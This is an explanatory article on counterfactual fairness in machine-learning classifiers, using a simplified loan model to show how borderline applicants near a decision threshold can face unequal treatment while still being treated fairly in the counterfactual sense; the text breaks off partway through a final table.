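# Borderline individuals and individual discrimination in models that satisfy counterfactual fairness

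## Classifiers, counterfactuals and two ideas of fairness to individuals

Counterfactual fairness is one of the best-known definitions of fairness in machine learning. It applies to each person separately, and requires that an automated decision about them, such as whether to grant a loan or admit a student, would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. For example, a woman should get the same decision she would have got if she were a man. A model can satisfy this requirement for a woman and still show signs of discriminating against her. This can happen when the model gives her and her hypothetical male counterpart the same decision but rejects people who closely resemble her more often than people who closely resemble him. Borderline individuals, whose own score or whose counterpart's score is close to the cut-off for acceptance, are the most exposed to this.

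### Scores, thresholds and protected attributes

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a small number of classes, such as accept or reject for a loan application. Many classifiers work in two stages. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) write these stages as a scoring function and a threshold. The classifier returns 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. The score can change slightly as an applicant's record changes, but the decision can only switch between accept and reject.

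A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which decisions should not depend. A classifier can still discriminate when the protected attribute is left out of its inputs, an approach that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call fairness through unawareness. *Counterfactual Fairness* illustrates this with car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents, and that members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do but drive no more aggressively. An insurer that charges more for red cars will then overcharge that group, even if it never looks at race. European Union law calls this kind of problem indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts members of a protected group at a disadvantage.

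### A simplified loan model

Working out what an applicant's record would have looked like had she been a man requires an account of how the record came about. A structural causal model gives that account as a set of equations, each of which computes one recorded feature from its causes, which are other recorded features and a background factor. The background factors, written U, represent everything that influenced the record but does not appear in it. The protected attribute does not affect them.

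Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, built a lending example of this kind by adding gender to an earlier model by other researchers. A bank looks at annual salary (X1) and account balance (X2), both in dollars. It does not look at gender (A), where A = 1 marks women, the protected group. A simplified version of their model has two equations and a decision rule:

- X1 = U1 − 15,000·A
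- X2 = 0.3·X1 − 1,200·A + U2
- The bank accepts the application if X1 + 5·X2 exceeds 225,000.

In this invented society, a woman earns 15,000 less than she would have earned as a man. Her balance is lower by 1,200 through a direct penalty and by another 4,500 because it depends on salary (0.3 × 15,000). Alvarez and Ruggieri suggest that such penalties can be read as the present effect of women having been discouraged in the past from entering well-paid, male-dominated fields.

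The simplified model uses fixed penalties. In the original, which Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) kept in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, the extended version of their paper, the penalties vary at random from woman to woman. The salary penalty is 1,500 times a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean 10, and the balance penalty is 300 times a draw from a chi-squared distribution with mean 4. The simplified model replaces each draw with its average, which gives penalties of 15,000 and 1,200. It also lets U1 take any value, whereas the original produces it in steps of 10,000. Fixed penalties are somewhat less realistic, because two women with identical background factors always lose the same amount, but they give every applicant exactly one counterfactual, which can be found with a few lines of arithmetic.

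Both versions rest on assumptions that cannot be fully tested with the data. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no variable causes itself, even indirectly, that background factors enter each equation by addition, and that the variables in the model share no hidden common cause. They call the last assumption "particularly deceitful" because a hidden common cause is hard to detect and correct for. They also treat the causal model as a view of the problem that the parties have agreed on, and accept that other models might describe the same data.

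### Computing a counterfactual

A person's counterfactual is the set of features the causal model gives that person when the protected attribute takes its other value. The standard method for computing it, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. For example, a woman might have a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 26,000.

1. *Abduction* works backwards from her record to her background factors. Her salary equation gives U1 = 100,000 + 15,000 = 115,000. Her balance equation gives U2 = 26,000 − 30,000 + 1,200 = −2,800.
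2. *Action* sets A to 0 and leaves the background factors alone.
3. *Prediction* runs the equations forward again. As a man she would have a salary of 115,000 and a balance of 0.3 × 115,000 − 2,800 = 31,700.

The bank gives her a score of 100,000 + 5 × 26,000 = 230,000. Her counterfactual scores 115,000 + 5 × 31,700 = 273,500. Both scores exceed 225,000, so the bank accepts both.

The difference between the two scores is 43,500, and it is the same for every woman in the model. Substituting the two equations into the bank's formula shows why:

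score = 2.5·U1 + 5·U2 − 43,500·A

The bank never sees A, but being a woman still lowers the applicant's score by 43,500. Salary accounts for 15,000 of this, and balance, which the bank multiplies by five, accounts for the other 28,500.

The simplified figures stay close to the original ones. Alvarez and Ruggieri's example is a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,948, whose counterfactual has 50,796 and 13,852. The simplified equations give 50,000 and 13,648. She and her counterfactual both fall well short of the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses both, which counts as the same decision just as accepting both would.

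Abduction sometimes requires more than subtraction. In a study of law students, Kusner and colleagues assumed that an unrecorded quality, the student's knowledge, influenced both grades and test scores. A student's grades and scores do not determine the exact value of that quality, so abduction yields a probability distribution over its possible values, and the counterfactual is also a distribution. In 2023, Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both a simulation-based method of this kind and subtraction on the same law school data and found no difference in their results.

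### Counterfactual fairness

With counterfactuals in hand, the definition is short. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with any features x and any protected attribute a,

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Ŷ is the decision. The arrow stands for the action step: Ŷ(A←a′, U) is the decision that would follow if the attribute were set to a′ while the background factors stayed as they were. The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides and contains the person's actual record, which is the evidence that abduction uses. So the left side describes the decision for the person as she is, the right side describes the decision for her counterfactual, and the two must be equally likely to come out either way.

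In the loan model, nothing random remains once abduction has recovered U1 and U2. Each probability is then 0 or 1, so the equation requires only that a person and their counterfactual receive the same decision. Kusner and colleagues also consider a stricter version, which requires the two decisions to be the same with certainty, not just equally probable. The two versions are equivalent for a deterministic rule like the bank's.

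A model can satisfy the definition for one person but fail it as a whole. Kusner and colleagues require the equation to hold for all values of x and a, and so for every applicant. The bank's rule fails that test. A second woman, with a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 22,000, scores 200,000 and is rejected, but her counterfactual scores 243,500 and would get the loan. The bank is counterfactually unfair to her, although it passes for the first applicant. Alvarez and Ruggieri apply the check one person at a time in their experiments, and when they describe a case of discrimination as counterfactually fair, they mean that the model passes for that person.

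### Individual fairness

An older idea compares people with one another and does not need a causal model. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, and they make it precise with two measures of distance. The first, d(x, y), says how different two people x and y are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, D, says how different their treatment is. The requirement is that

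D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: it caps how fast the output of a function may change as its input changes.

Dwork and colleagues let the classifier decide partly at random, so M(x) is a set of probabilities, one for each outcome. With only two outcomes, one natural choice for D is the difference between two people's chances of acceptance. If the distance between two applicants is 0.1 and the first has a 70% chance of a loan, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%. The condition does not determine which of them should have the higher chance. A classifier that gave everyone the same chance would satisfy it, and so might many useful classifiers.

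A hard threshold makes this form of the condition difficult to satisfy. Anyone above the line has a chance of 1 and anyone below it a chance of 0, so two people on opposite sides differ in treatment by the maximum possible amount, however alike they are. The condition could hold only if d assigned every such pair the maximum distance of 1. Bian and You state the requirement for a scoring function, with a constant that limits how steeply the score may change. A score can comfortably meet that version while the decisions based on it still jump at the threshold.

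Individual fairness then depends on the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues say the measure should ideally capture who is truly alike for the purpose in question, but concede that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They want it to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator or civil rights organisation, rather than the company making the decisions, would typically supply it. They consider it one of the hardest parts of their proposal to justify the assumption that such a measure is available. Individual fairness prescribes no particular measure, which Kusner and colleagues see as a strength because it keeps the idea general, and as a weakness because it leaves no unified way to define similarity.

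The two definitions therefore require different evidence. Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of that person and depends on the causal model used to produce that version, whereas individual fairness compares pairs of real people and depends on the measure of distance between them. A classifier that satisfies one definition does not necessarily satisfy the other.

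### Two ways of changing a protected attribute

"Had she been a man" can mean changing only the protected attribute and keeping everything else in the record as it is, which Alvarez and Ruggieri call a *ceteris paribus* change ("all else being equal"). It can also mean changing the attribute together with whatever it influences, a *mutatis mutandis* change ("changing what needs to be changed"). Counterfactual fairness uses the second meaning. Discrimination testing usually uses the first, for instance when researchers send employers matched job applications under names that suggest different races.

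*Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) illustrates the choice of comparator with a university that grants tenure by counting publications. Clara and Mike each have 12 papers and neither gets tenure, so comparing them gives no sign of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers suggests that parenthood reduces women's publications more than men's. Vincent has 18 papers and tenure. If motherhood accounts for the six-paper gap, Vincent's career better represents what Clara's would have been without that burden, and comparing her with him supports her claim of discrimination.

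The paper also defines the two comparators formally. A ceteris paribus comparator is someone from the other group whose recorded features are within a small distance of those of the complainant, the person whose treatment is being tested. For a mutatis mutandis comparator, the distance measure takes group membership into account, so two people with different records can count as similar. One way to build such a measure is to compute the complainant's counterfactual and then look for people from the other group whose records are close to it.

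The loan model shows how far apart the two comparisons can be.

| | Salary | Balance | U1 | U2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant (a woman) | 100,000 | 26,000 | 115,000 | −2,800 | 230,000 |
| A man with the same record | 100,000 | 26,000 | 100,000 | −4,000 | 230,000 |
| Her counterfactual (as a man) | 115,000 | 31,700 | 115,000 | −2,800 | 273,500 |

The man in the second row has the same salary and balance as she does, so the bank must give him the same score. The bank uses only salary and balance for every applicant, so a ceteris paribus change can never alter its decision. But his background factors are lower than hers, since he reached the same record without the penalties she had to overcome. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) argue that if a woman needs more effort to reach a given record, it is unfair to compare her with men without adjusting for the difference.

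That argument draws on a critique by the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. She holds that race is a social category that shapes people's circumstances, and that comparing people who are identical except for race misrepresents what race is. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept much of this, but she largely opposes causal modelling in discrimination testing, while they want to improve it. In 2025 they call the second kind of change clearly preferable when one regards the protected attribute as a social construct. *Mutatis Mutandis* states the preference less firmly, and accepts that the ceteris paribus comparison can be useful for uncovering direct discrimination, in which the decision-maker uses the attribute itself, or when no alternative is available.

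Under the mutatis mutandis reading, the bank passes the check for the first applicant, since she and her counterfactual both get the loan. Their margins, the distances between their scores and the threshold, are 5,000 for her and 48,500 for him. If her balance were 1,000 lower, her score would be exactly 225,000 and the bank would reject her. His balance would have to fall by 9,700 for the bank to reject him. The check compares only the two decisions. It doesn't take into account margins, or how the bank treats other women with records like hers and other men with records like his.

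## What counterfactual fairness guarantees and what it leaves open

Passing the counterfactual check for every applicant is a strict requirement, because a gain for one person cannot offset a loss to another. Many audits instead average over people, and the average can look good even when many decisions depend on gender. Even the strict requirement does not limit how differently a classifier treats two people who are similar but not identical.

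### The exact requirement

For a deterministic classifier, counterfactual fairness requires that a person and their counterfactual get the same decision, not just that they do equally well on average. The definition compares probabilities given the person's recorded features, and those features determine the person's actual decision. The person therefore gets that decision with probability 1, so the counterfactual must too.

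This remains true when the causal model cannot recover a person's background factors exactly. Suppose a law school admits a woman whose grades and test scores are consistent with several levels of knowledge. Her male counterfactual would be admitted at levels with a combined probability of 70%. The two sides of the equation are then 1 and 0.7, so the school fails the requirement in her case. Nothing can offset the 30% chance that the school would have rejected him, because admission is the best outcome he could get at any level.

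*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) states the counterfactual fairness requirement for a person whose background factors are fixed, so any remaining randomness comes from the classifier itself.

### Tolerances on the average

Exact equality for everyone is hard to achieve, so researchers often allow a small amount of unfairness across a dataset. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, write counterfactual fairness as a limit on an average:

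E[ maxₛ d(h(V), h(Vₛ)) ] ≤ ε

Here V is a person's features, Vₛ is the same person's features with the protected attribute set to s, h is the classifier, and d is the distance between two outputs. E is the average over the population, and ε is the tolerance. If d is 1 when two decisions differ and 0 when they match, the left side is the share of people whose decision would change. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a similar measure, the Unfairness Score, but it keeps all other factors fixed when the attribute changes.

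A distance is never negative, so flips in opposite directions cannot cancel. But the average is taken over everyone, including people whose decisions were never in doubt. For example, a model with a flip rate of 2% among 10,000 applicants would pass an audit with a tolerance of 0.02. If all 200 flips fall among the 500 applicants nearest the threshold, the flip rate is 40% in that group and zero among the other 9,500.

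The example assumes that flips are as concentrated as possible. Flips do cluster around the threshold, because a decision changes only when the threshold lies between a person's score and their counterfactual's. In the loan model, among women, only those who score above 181,500 and at most 225,000 can have their decisions flip.

### Randomised decisions

If a classifier decides partly at random, equal probabilities do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose a bank gives both a woman and her counterfactual a 70% chance of a loan, and draws separately for each. The bank satisfies the equation exactly, but the two decisions differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Kusner and colleagues were unsure whether adding independent randomness to a decision would itself be unfair. One of them, the statistician Ricardo Silva, later dismissed such cases as practically useless, and argued in *Counterfactual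 Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that changing the definition to exclude them would obscure its link to a person's actual record.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) gives a stronger example. Its predictor forecasts success from height and charm, a hidden trait that a person has or lacks with equal probability. It predicts success for short people who have charm and tall people who lack it. Everyone has a 50% chance of a favourable prediction at either height, so the predictor satisfies the equation. Yet changing a person's height while keeping their charm fixed always reverses the prediction. A classifier that computes its decisions from the record alone could not do this, because the record doesn't reveal charm.

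### Net effects on a group

Opposite flips can cancel when an auditor measures the net effect of an attribute on a group. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed two measures of this kind. A decision rule is fair on average causal effect (FACE) if changing the protected attribute would make no difference to the average outcome of the whole population. It is fair on average causal effect on the treated (FACT) if the same holds for the average outcome of one group, such as women:

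E[ Y⁽ᵃ⁾ − Y⁽ᵃ′⁾ | A = a ] = 0

Y⁽ᵃ⁾ is a person's outcome with the attribute at its actual value and Y⁽ᵃ′⁾ is the outcome with it changed. The difference can be positive or negative. Suppose that, out of 100 women, 10 lose a loan because they are women and 10 gain one for the same reason. The results depend on the measure:

| Measure | Calculation for the 100 women | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact requirement | Compare each woman's decision with her counterfactual's | Fails for 20 women |
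| Average distance | 20 flips ÷ 100 | 0.20 |
| Net effect | (10 gains − 10 losses) ÷ 100 | 0 |

Kusner and colleagues warned in 2017 that a constraint on the average effect would allow a model to discriminate strongly against half of the population and strongly in favour of the other half. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) notes the same limitation of FACE, which averages over the population without examining how the effect varies within it.

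Khademi and colleagues presented FACE and FACT as measures of group fairness, distinct from individual definitions such as counterfactual fairness. Their method for estimating FACT also differs from a counterfactual check. It matches each woman with a man who has similar recorded features and uses his outcome to estimate the one she would have had as a man, so gender changes while the other recorded features stay roughly the same.

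Opposite flips require an attribute that helps some members of a group and harms others, so they cannot occur among women in the loan model, where being a woman lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. An auditor who suspects such mixed effects can look for them within subgroups. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The analysis combined FACE and FACT with causal forests, which divide people into small subgroups and estimate the effect in each.

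### Rules that satisfy the requirement for everyone

Counterfactual fairness leaves much open even when a classifier meets the exact requirement for every applicant. In the loan model, a woman and her counterfactual share the same background factors, U1 and U2, and differ in everything else, so a deterministic rule that always treats them alike can depend only on U1 and U2. Kusner and colleagues also show that any function of the background factors is counterfactually fair, so the counterfactually fair rules in this model are exactly the functions of U1 and U2.

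Counterfactual fairness gives one guarantee that applies to different people. A woman with a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 26,000 has the same background factors as a man with a salary of 115,000 and a balance of 31,700, so a counterfactually fair bank must treat them alike. But the guarantee covers only exact matches in background factors, and few applicants will have one when features are measured in dollars.

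Counterfactual fairness doesn't limit how differently a model can treat two people who almost match. A bank could calculate U1 to the nearest dollar and accept an applicant only if the number is even. The woman who earns 100,000 has a U1 of 115,000 and gets her loan. A woman who earns 100,001 has a U1 of 115,001 and doesn't, even if she has the same U2. The rule is still counterfactually fair to everyone, because changing an applicant's gender never changes U1.

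No bank would choose this rule, because it would predict repayment very badly. Counterfactual fairness still allows it, because the definition doesn't require accuracy. Silva makes the same point by noting that a coin flip can serve as a counterfactually fair predictor. Silva regards counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information a predictor may use. Whoever builds the predictor must add any other requirements, including accuracy.

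Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions. A law school can predict each applicant's first-year grades separately, but when places are limited, one person's offer depends on who else applied. Silva says the original definition was never meant to guide predictions that use information about several people.

### How this differs from treating similar people similarly

The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues would rule out the even-number bank. If two women whose salaries differ by a dollar are very close on the agreed measure of similarity, their chances of a loan must also be very close, but the bank gives one a chance of 1 and the other 0.

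A more sensible bank might accept everyone for whom 2.5·U1 + 5·U2 exceeds 250,000. This rule is counterfactually fair to everyone in the loan model and has a clear purpose, but its hard threshold also violates the Lipschitz condition. The condition therefore cannot be used to distinguish this reasonable rule from the absurd one.

Randomisation offers a partial solution. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies how to turn a randomised classifier that treats similar people similarly into one that makes fixed decisions. A simple method is to draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and accept everyone whose chance of acceptance exceeds it. Two applicants with chances of 70% and 65% then get different decisions only if the number falls between 0.65 and 0.70, which happens with 5% probability. The paper proves that no other method preserves fairness better. But the protection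 ends once the bank draws its number, because the number then acts as an ordinary threshold, and people just above and just below it get opposite decisions.

The Lipschitz condition, in turn, does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose the agreed measure of similarity uses recorded salary and balance. A woman and her counterfactual differ by 15,000 in salary and 5,700 in balance, so the condition may allow a large difference in their chances of getting a loan. A lender could make everyone's chance rise smoothly with salary and balance, satisfy the condition, and still give every woman a lower chance than her counterfactual.

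Kusner and colleagues briefly discuss how counterfactual fairness relates to individual fairness. They note that philosophers have long connected counterfactuals with similarity, since theories of counterfactuals rely on a notion of distance between possible worlds. They also note that when a predictor is a deterministic function of some set of variables, individual fairness can be defined as equal treatment of people with the same values of those variables, in a way that is also counterfactually fair. This reconciles the two ideas for people whose values match exactly, but it does not limit how quickly treatment may change between people whose values are only close.

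*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adjusting an existing predictor's scores to make them counterfactually fair. The method groups people with similar values of a hidden variable, such as a student's ability, and adjusts the scores within each group. The proof that it works requires a separate assumption that the distribution of scores changes only gradually as ability changes. Without this assumption, equalising scores among people of similar ability would not ensure fairness at any particular level of ability.

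### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. It concerns only these overall shares, and Dwork and colleagues gave several examples of classifiers that satisfy it but are "blatantly unfair" to individuals. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that meets its target for women by admitting only those who faced fewer barriers. Counterfactual fairness appeared to protect individuals better, but Rosenblatt and Witter argued that it is basically equivalent to demographic parity across a whole population.

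One half of their argument runs from counterfactual fairness to parity. For women and men in the loan model, it takes three steps:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ(A←0) = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ(A←0) = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The first equality comes from averaging counterfactual fairness over all women, whose acceptance rate is the same as it would have been had they been men. The second follows from the assumption that background factors have the same distribution among women and men. The last holds because A is already 0 for men, so setting it to 0 changes nothing.

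The argument can fail at its middle step. The protected attribute does not affect the background factors, but the two can still be associated, for example because a bank's advertising attracts different kinds of women and men. Suppose a bank accepts everyone whose background factor U1 exceeds 110,000, and that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants qualify. The bank is counterfactually fair to every applicant but still accepts men and women at very different rates.

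Kusner and colleagues had already set out conditions under which a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity, and Silva agrees that it does in the simplest causal models. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in a well-known graduate admissions case, assuming no hidden common cause. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) examines equalised odds, which requires error rates to match across groups. It shows that the link with counterfactual fairness fails when a hidden attribute is associated with the protected one. Training an image classifier to be counterfactually fair can then widen the gap in error rates.

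Rosenblatt and Witter's argument in the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness, is more contentious. They take any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as an estimate of a person's background factors. They then define a new predictor that returns this estimate. Changing the protected attribute does not change the estimate, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair under a causal model in which the estimate is the background factor.

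Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. In Silva's counterexample, one recorded feature has a bell-shaped distribution in each group, and a predictor scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. Both groups have the same distribution of scores, so the predictor satisfies parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the value a person has and the value they would have had in the other group. No dataset can reveal that correlation, because nobody appears in both groups.

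Suppose the correlation between an applicant's score and their counterfactual's score is 0.5, and a school admits everyone above their own group's average. A woman one standard deviation above the average gets in, but her counterfactual has only a 72% chance of admission. For a woman just 0.1 standard deviations above the average, the counterfactual's chance is 52%. Both groups have an admission rate of 50%, but for applicants near the cut-off, the decision depends heavily on which group they belong to.

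If the correlation were exactly 1, everyone would keep the same position in the other group and the predictor would be counterfactually fair. Silva accepts this, but points out that the conclusion then depends on a strong causal assumption and that parity adds little to it.

Rosenblatt and Witter had acknowledged part of this problem by citing earlier work, which shows that a predictor that satisfies parity need not be counterfactually fair under a causal model that has already been specified. They considered a different situation, in which the analyst starts with only the predictor and may choose the causal model. They and Silva therefore disagree about whether an analyst may choose a model to suit the predictor. Silva has the better case on guarantees to individuals. A woman who asks how the bank would have treated her as a man needs a model of how her salary and balance came about, and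 the analyst cannot build one from the bank's own scores.

Generali Lince and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of the hidden variable. They tested this on artificial data in which ability raised the recorded feature in one group and lowered it in the other. A method that enforced only overall parity removed the parity violation but left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness, because it matched high values in one group with high values in the other, which paired the most able people with the least able. Their own method, which enforced parity at each level of ability, removed both problems.

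The difference was smaller on real data about American law students. With ability estimated from a causal model, 8.8% of the original unfairness remained under the parity-only method and 0.9% under the proposed method, with almost the same accuracy. When a neural network estimated ability instead, the parity-only method's measured unfairness was 16.6 times that of the original model. Parity may come close to counterfactual fairness in some datasets, but an auditor cannot establish this without a trustworthy estimate of the hidden variable.

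### What the dispute means for individuals

If Rosenblatt and Witter were right about both halves of their claim, counterfactual fairness would guarantee individuals no more than equal acceptance rates between groups. If only the first half holds, so that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates but not the reverse, comparing rates is still a useful test. Provided background factors have the same distribution in each group, unequal rates show that the classifier is counterfactually unfair to someone, though not to whom. Equal rates don't show that it is counterfactually fair to any particular person.

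Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments show that neither counterfactual fairness nor demographic parity does much to determine how individuals are ranked. They compared several prediction methods on the law school data, including two that adjusted scores to achieve parity and one from Kusner and colleagues that used estimated knowledge. Statistical tests found no parity violation in any of these three, and in their view all three could count as counterfactually fair. But when they ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men by predicted grades, the knowledge-based method produced a very different order from the other two. Silva replies that unstable rankings are unsurprising, because the recorded features predict law school grades poorly.

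Rosenblatt and Witter proposed that a fair method should also preserve the order of people within each group. If the original model ranked one woman above another, she would stay above her. This would constrain how a classifier treats different people, which counterfactual fairness does only for exact matches. A threshold could still fall between two women with nearly identical scores.

Enforcing parity can also make the treatment of similar people less consistent. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two groups whose score distributions differ. A single threshold treats people with similar records consistently but accepts the groups at different rates. Separate thresholds equalise the rates but give different decisions to some people with similar records. *On the (In)Compatibility between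 Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that if the original predictor violates parity, then under a further assumption the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity cannot meet a Lipschitz condition.

Whether such a split is unfair depends on which people count as similar. Under the rule with a cut-off of 250,000, a woman and a man who both have a salary of 100,000 and a balance of 26,000 score 273,500 and 230,000 respectively, so the bank accepts her and rejects him. Someone who compares their records would see unequal treatment, while someone who accepts the causal model would see a correction for the penalties she faced.

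The guarantee to individuals therefore depends on the accuracy of the causal model behind it. Álvarez (2026) notes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two parties with different causal models can disagree about the degree to which the same criterion is satisfied or violated. If the salary penalty for women were 10,000 instead of 15,000, with the rest of the loan model unchanged, the total penalty would be 31,000 instead of 43,500. The bank with the 250,000 cut-off would then overcorrect women's scores, and its rule would no longer be counterfactually fair.

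## How a threshold hides unequal treatment

A yes-or-no decision shows which side of the threshold a score falls on, but not how far away it is. In the loan model, the 43,500-point penalty for being a woman changes the bank's decision only for women who score between 181,500 and 225,000. Other women lose just as many points, but they and their counterfactuals fall on the same side of the threshold.

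### Three women with the same penalty

Ana, Beth and Carol all apply to the bank. Carol's record is the one from the earlier worked example.

| | Salary | Balance | Her score | Decision | Her counterfactual's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 | Reject | 223,500 | Reject |
| Beth | 90,000 | 24,000 | 210,000 | Reject | 253,500 | Accept |
| Carol | 100,000 | 26,000 | 230,000 | Accept | 273,500 | Accept |

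All three women carry the same penalty, but only Beth's case violates counterfactual fairness, because of where the bank has set its threshold. Ana's case would be a violation at any threshold from 180,000 to just under 223,500, Beth's from 210,000 to just under 253,500, and Carol's from 230,000 to just under 273,500. Each range is 43,500 points wide, and only Beth's includes the actual threshold of 225,000.

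The check is therefore a poor measure of the size of a penalty. Given her actual score, Carol would pass it however large her penalty was, because her counterfactual would score higher and so would also be accepted. Beth would fail it with any penalty above 15,000.

### What Ana and Carol stand to lose

Carol's loan is less secure than her counterfactual's would be. The bank would reject her and still accept him if it raised its threshold to 235,000. It would also do so if it kept its threshold but retrained its model and gave balance a weight of 4.8 instead of 5, which would make her score 224,800 and his 267,160. Carol is also more vulnerable to a pay cut. Each dollar of salary adds 2.5 points to a score, one directly and 1.5 through balance, so a cut of 2,000 would bring her score down to the threshold, while his pay would have to fall by 19,400.

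The bank would reject Ana even if she were a man, but as a woman she is much further from getting the loan. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a similar case to explain how a model can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate. The bank rejects both the woman and her male counterfactual, but he is closer to the threshold. If the bank lowered its threshold to 220,000, he would get the loan and she would not. Changing the weight on balance to 5.1 would have the same effect, giving him a score of 226,070 and her a score of 182,000.

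Recourse is a person's ability to reverse a bad decision by changing their own circumstances. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) propose that recourse is fair to an individual if it would have taken the same effort had they belonged to another group. They argue that the measure of effort should account for knock-on effects, such as a pay rise that also increases savings. With those effects included, Ana needs a pay rise of just over 18,000 and her counterfactual needs one of just over 600.

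Their case study on the Adult dataset, which contains American census records, includes counterfactual versions of people whom a classifier had rejected. For a young married man from the United States, the easiest way to change the decision was to attend professional school, which rated 6.2 on the study's scale of effort. For a young married man from another country who got the same decision, it was to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week, which rated 64.2. These figures depend on an assumed causal model, and the researchers present the case study as preliminary.

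### Unequal margins in a classifier that is fair to everyone

An auditor who checked every woman in the loan model would eventually find someone like Beth. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that margins can be unequal even when no such person exists. In their example, income is measured relative to a cut-off of zero, and a single equation determines it:

X = (2 − A)·U

A person with A = 1 has an income of U, and their counterfactual with A = 0 has an income of 2U. The classifier accepts everyone with a positive income. Doubling a number never changes its sign, so each person gets the same decision as their counterfactual, and the classifier is counterfactually fair. But a person who is 5,000 below the cut-off with A = 1 would be 10,000 below it with A = 0, and would need twice the increase in income to be accepted.

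This example works because the classifier gives a fixed answer. If it instead gave each person a probability of acceptance that fell the further they were below the cut-off, a person and their counterfactual would usually have different probabilities, so the classifier would generally fail counterfactual fairness.

They also tested equalising margins by training the classifier on background factors instead of any feature that the protected attribute influences. On one artificial dataset, an ordinary classifier was 89.5% accurate, and the largest difference in recourse cost between a person and their counterfactual was 2.11. The classifier trained on background factors was 89.6% accurate and had no such difference. The researchers gave it the true background factors, which a real bank would have to estimate, so they treat its accuracy as an upper limit.

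### How a threshold can enlarge a difference

For Beth, the threshold turns a partial disadvantage into a total one. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) study how this affects whole groups in *Mind the Gap*. They imagine a company whose human recruiters hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The company trains a model that knows only each applicant's gender, so its best prediction is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

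To separate the two parts of this gap, they define the margin complement, which measures how much the threshold changes a prediction:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

S is the predicted probability, t is the threshold, and 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. M is −0.49 for each woman and +0.49 for each man. The threshold therefore accounts for 98 of the 100 percentage points, and the scores account for the other 2. Under Plecko and Bareinboim's causal assumptions, the gap in an optimal score reflects an existing gap in the outcomes, while the part due to the threshold is new.

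They call this effect bias amplification. They call the reverse, where a large gap in scores leaves only a small gap in decisions, bias amelioration. That term describes a group's acceptance rate better than it describes Ana and Carol's situation. The bank's threshold keeps their 43,500-point penalty from changing today's decisions, but it doesn't remove the penalty.

Plecko and Bareinboim also warn that a fairness guarantee for a score may no longer hold once someone applies a threshold to the score. This problem affects guarantees about averages. But if every person has exactly the same score as their counterfactual, the two must get the same decision at any threshold.

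### Group penalties and arbitrary splits

A hard threshold also gives different decisions to nearly identical people of the same gender, such as two women who score 225,000 and 225,001. This arbitrariness can affect any man or woman near the threshold.

The bank could remove the group penalty by adding 43,500 points to every woman's score. Each woman would then have the same margin as her counterfactual. But some applicants of both sexes would still miss or clear the threshold by only a few points, though they would not all be the same applicants as before.

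The two effects can combine. Suppose that small errors in the records, or differences between versions of the model, add a random amount to each score. If these amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 points, the chances of getting a loan are as follows:

| | Her chance | Her counterfactual's chance | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Almost 0% | 44% | 44 |
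| Beth | 7% | 99.8% | 93 |
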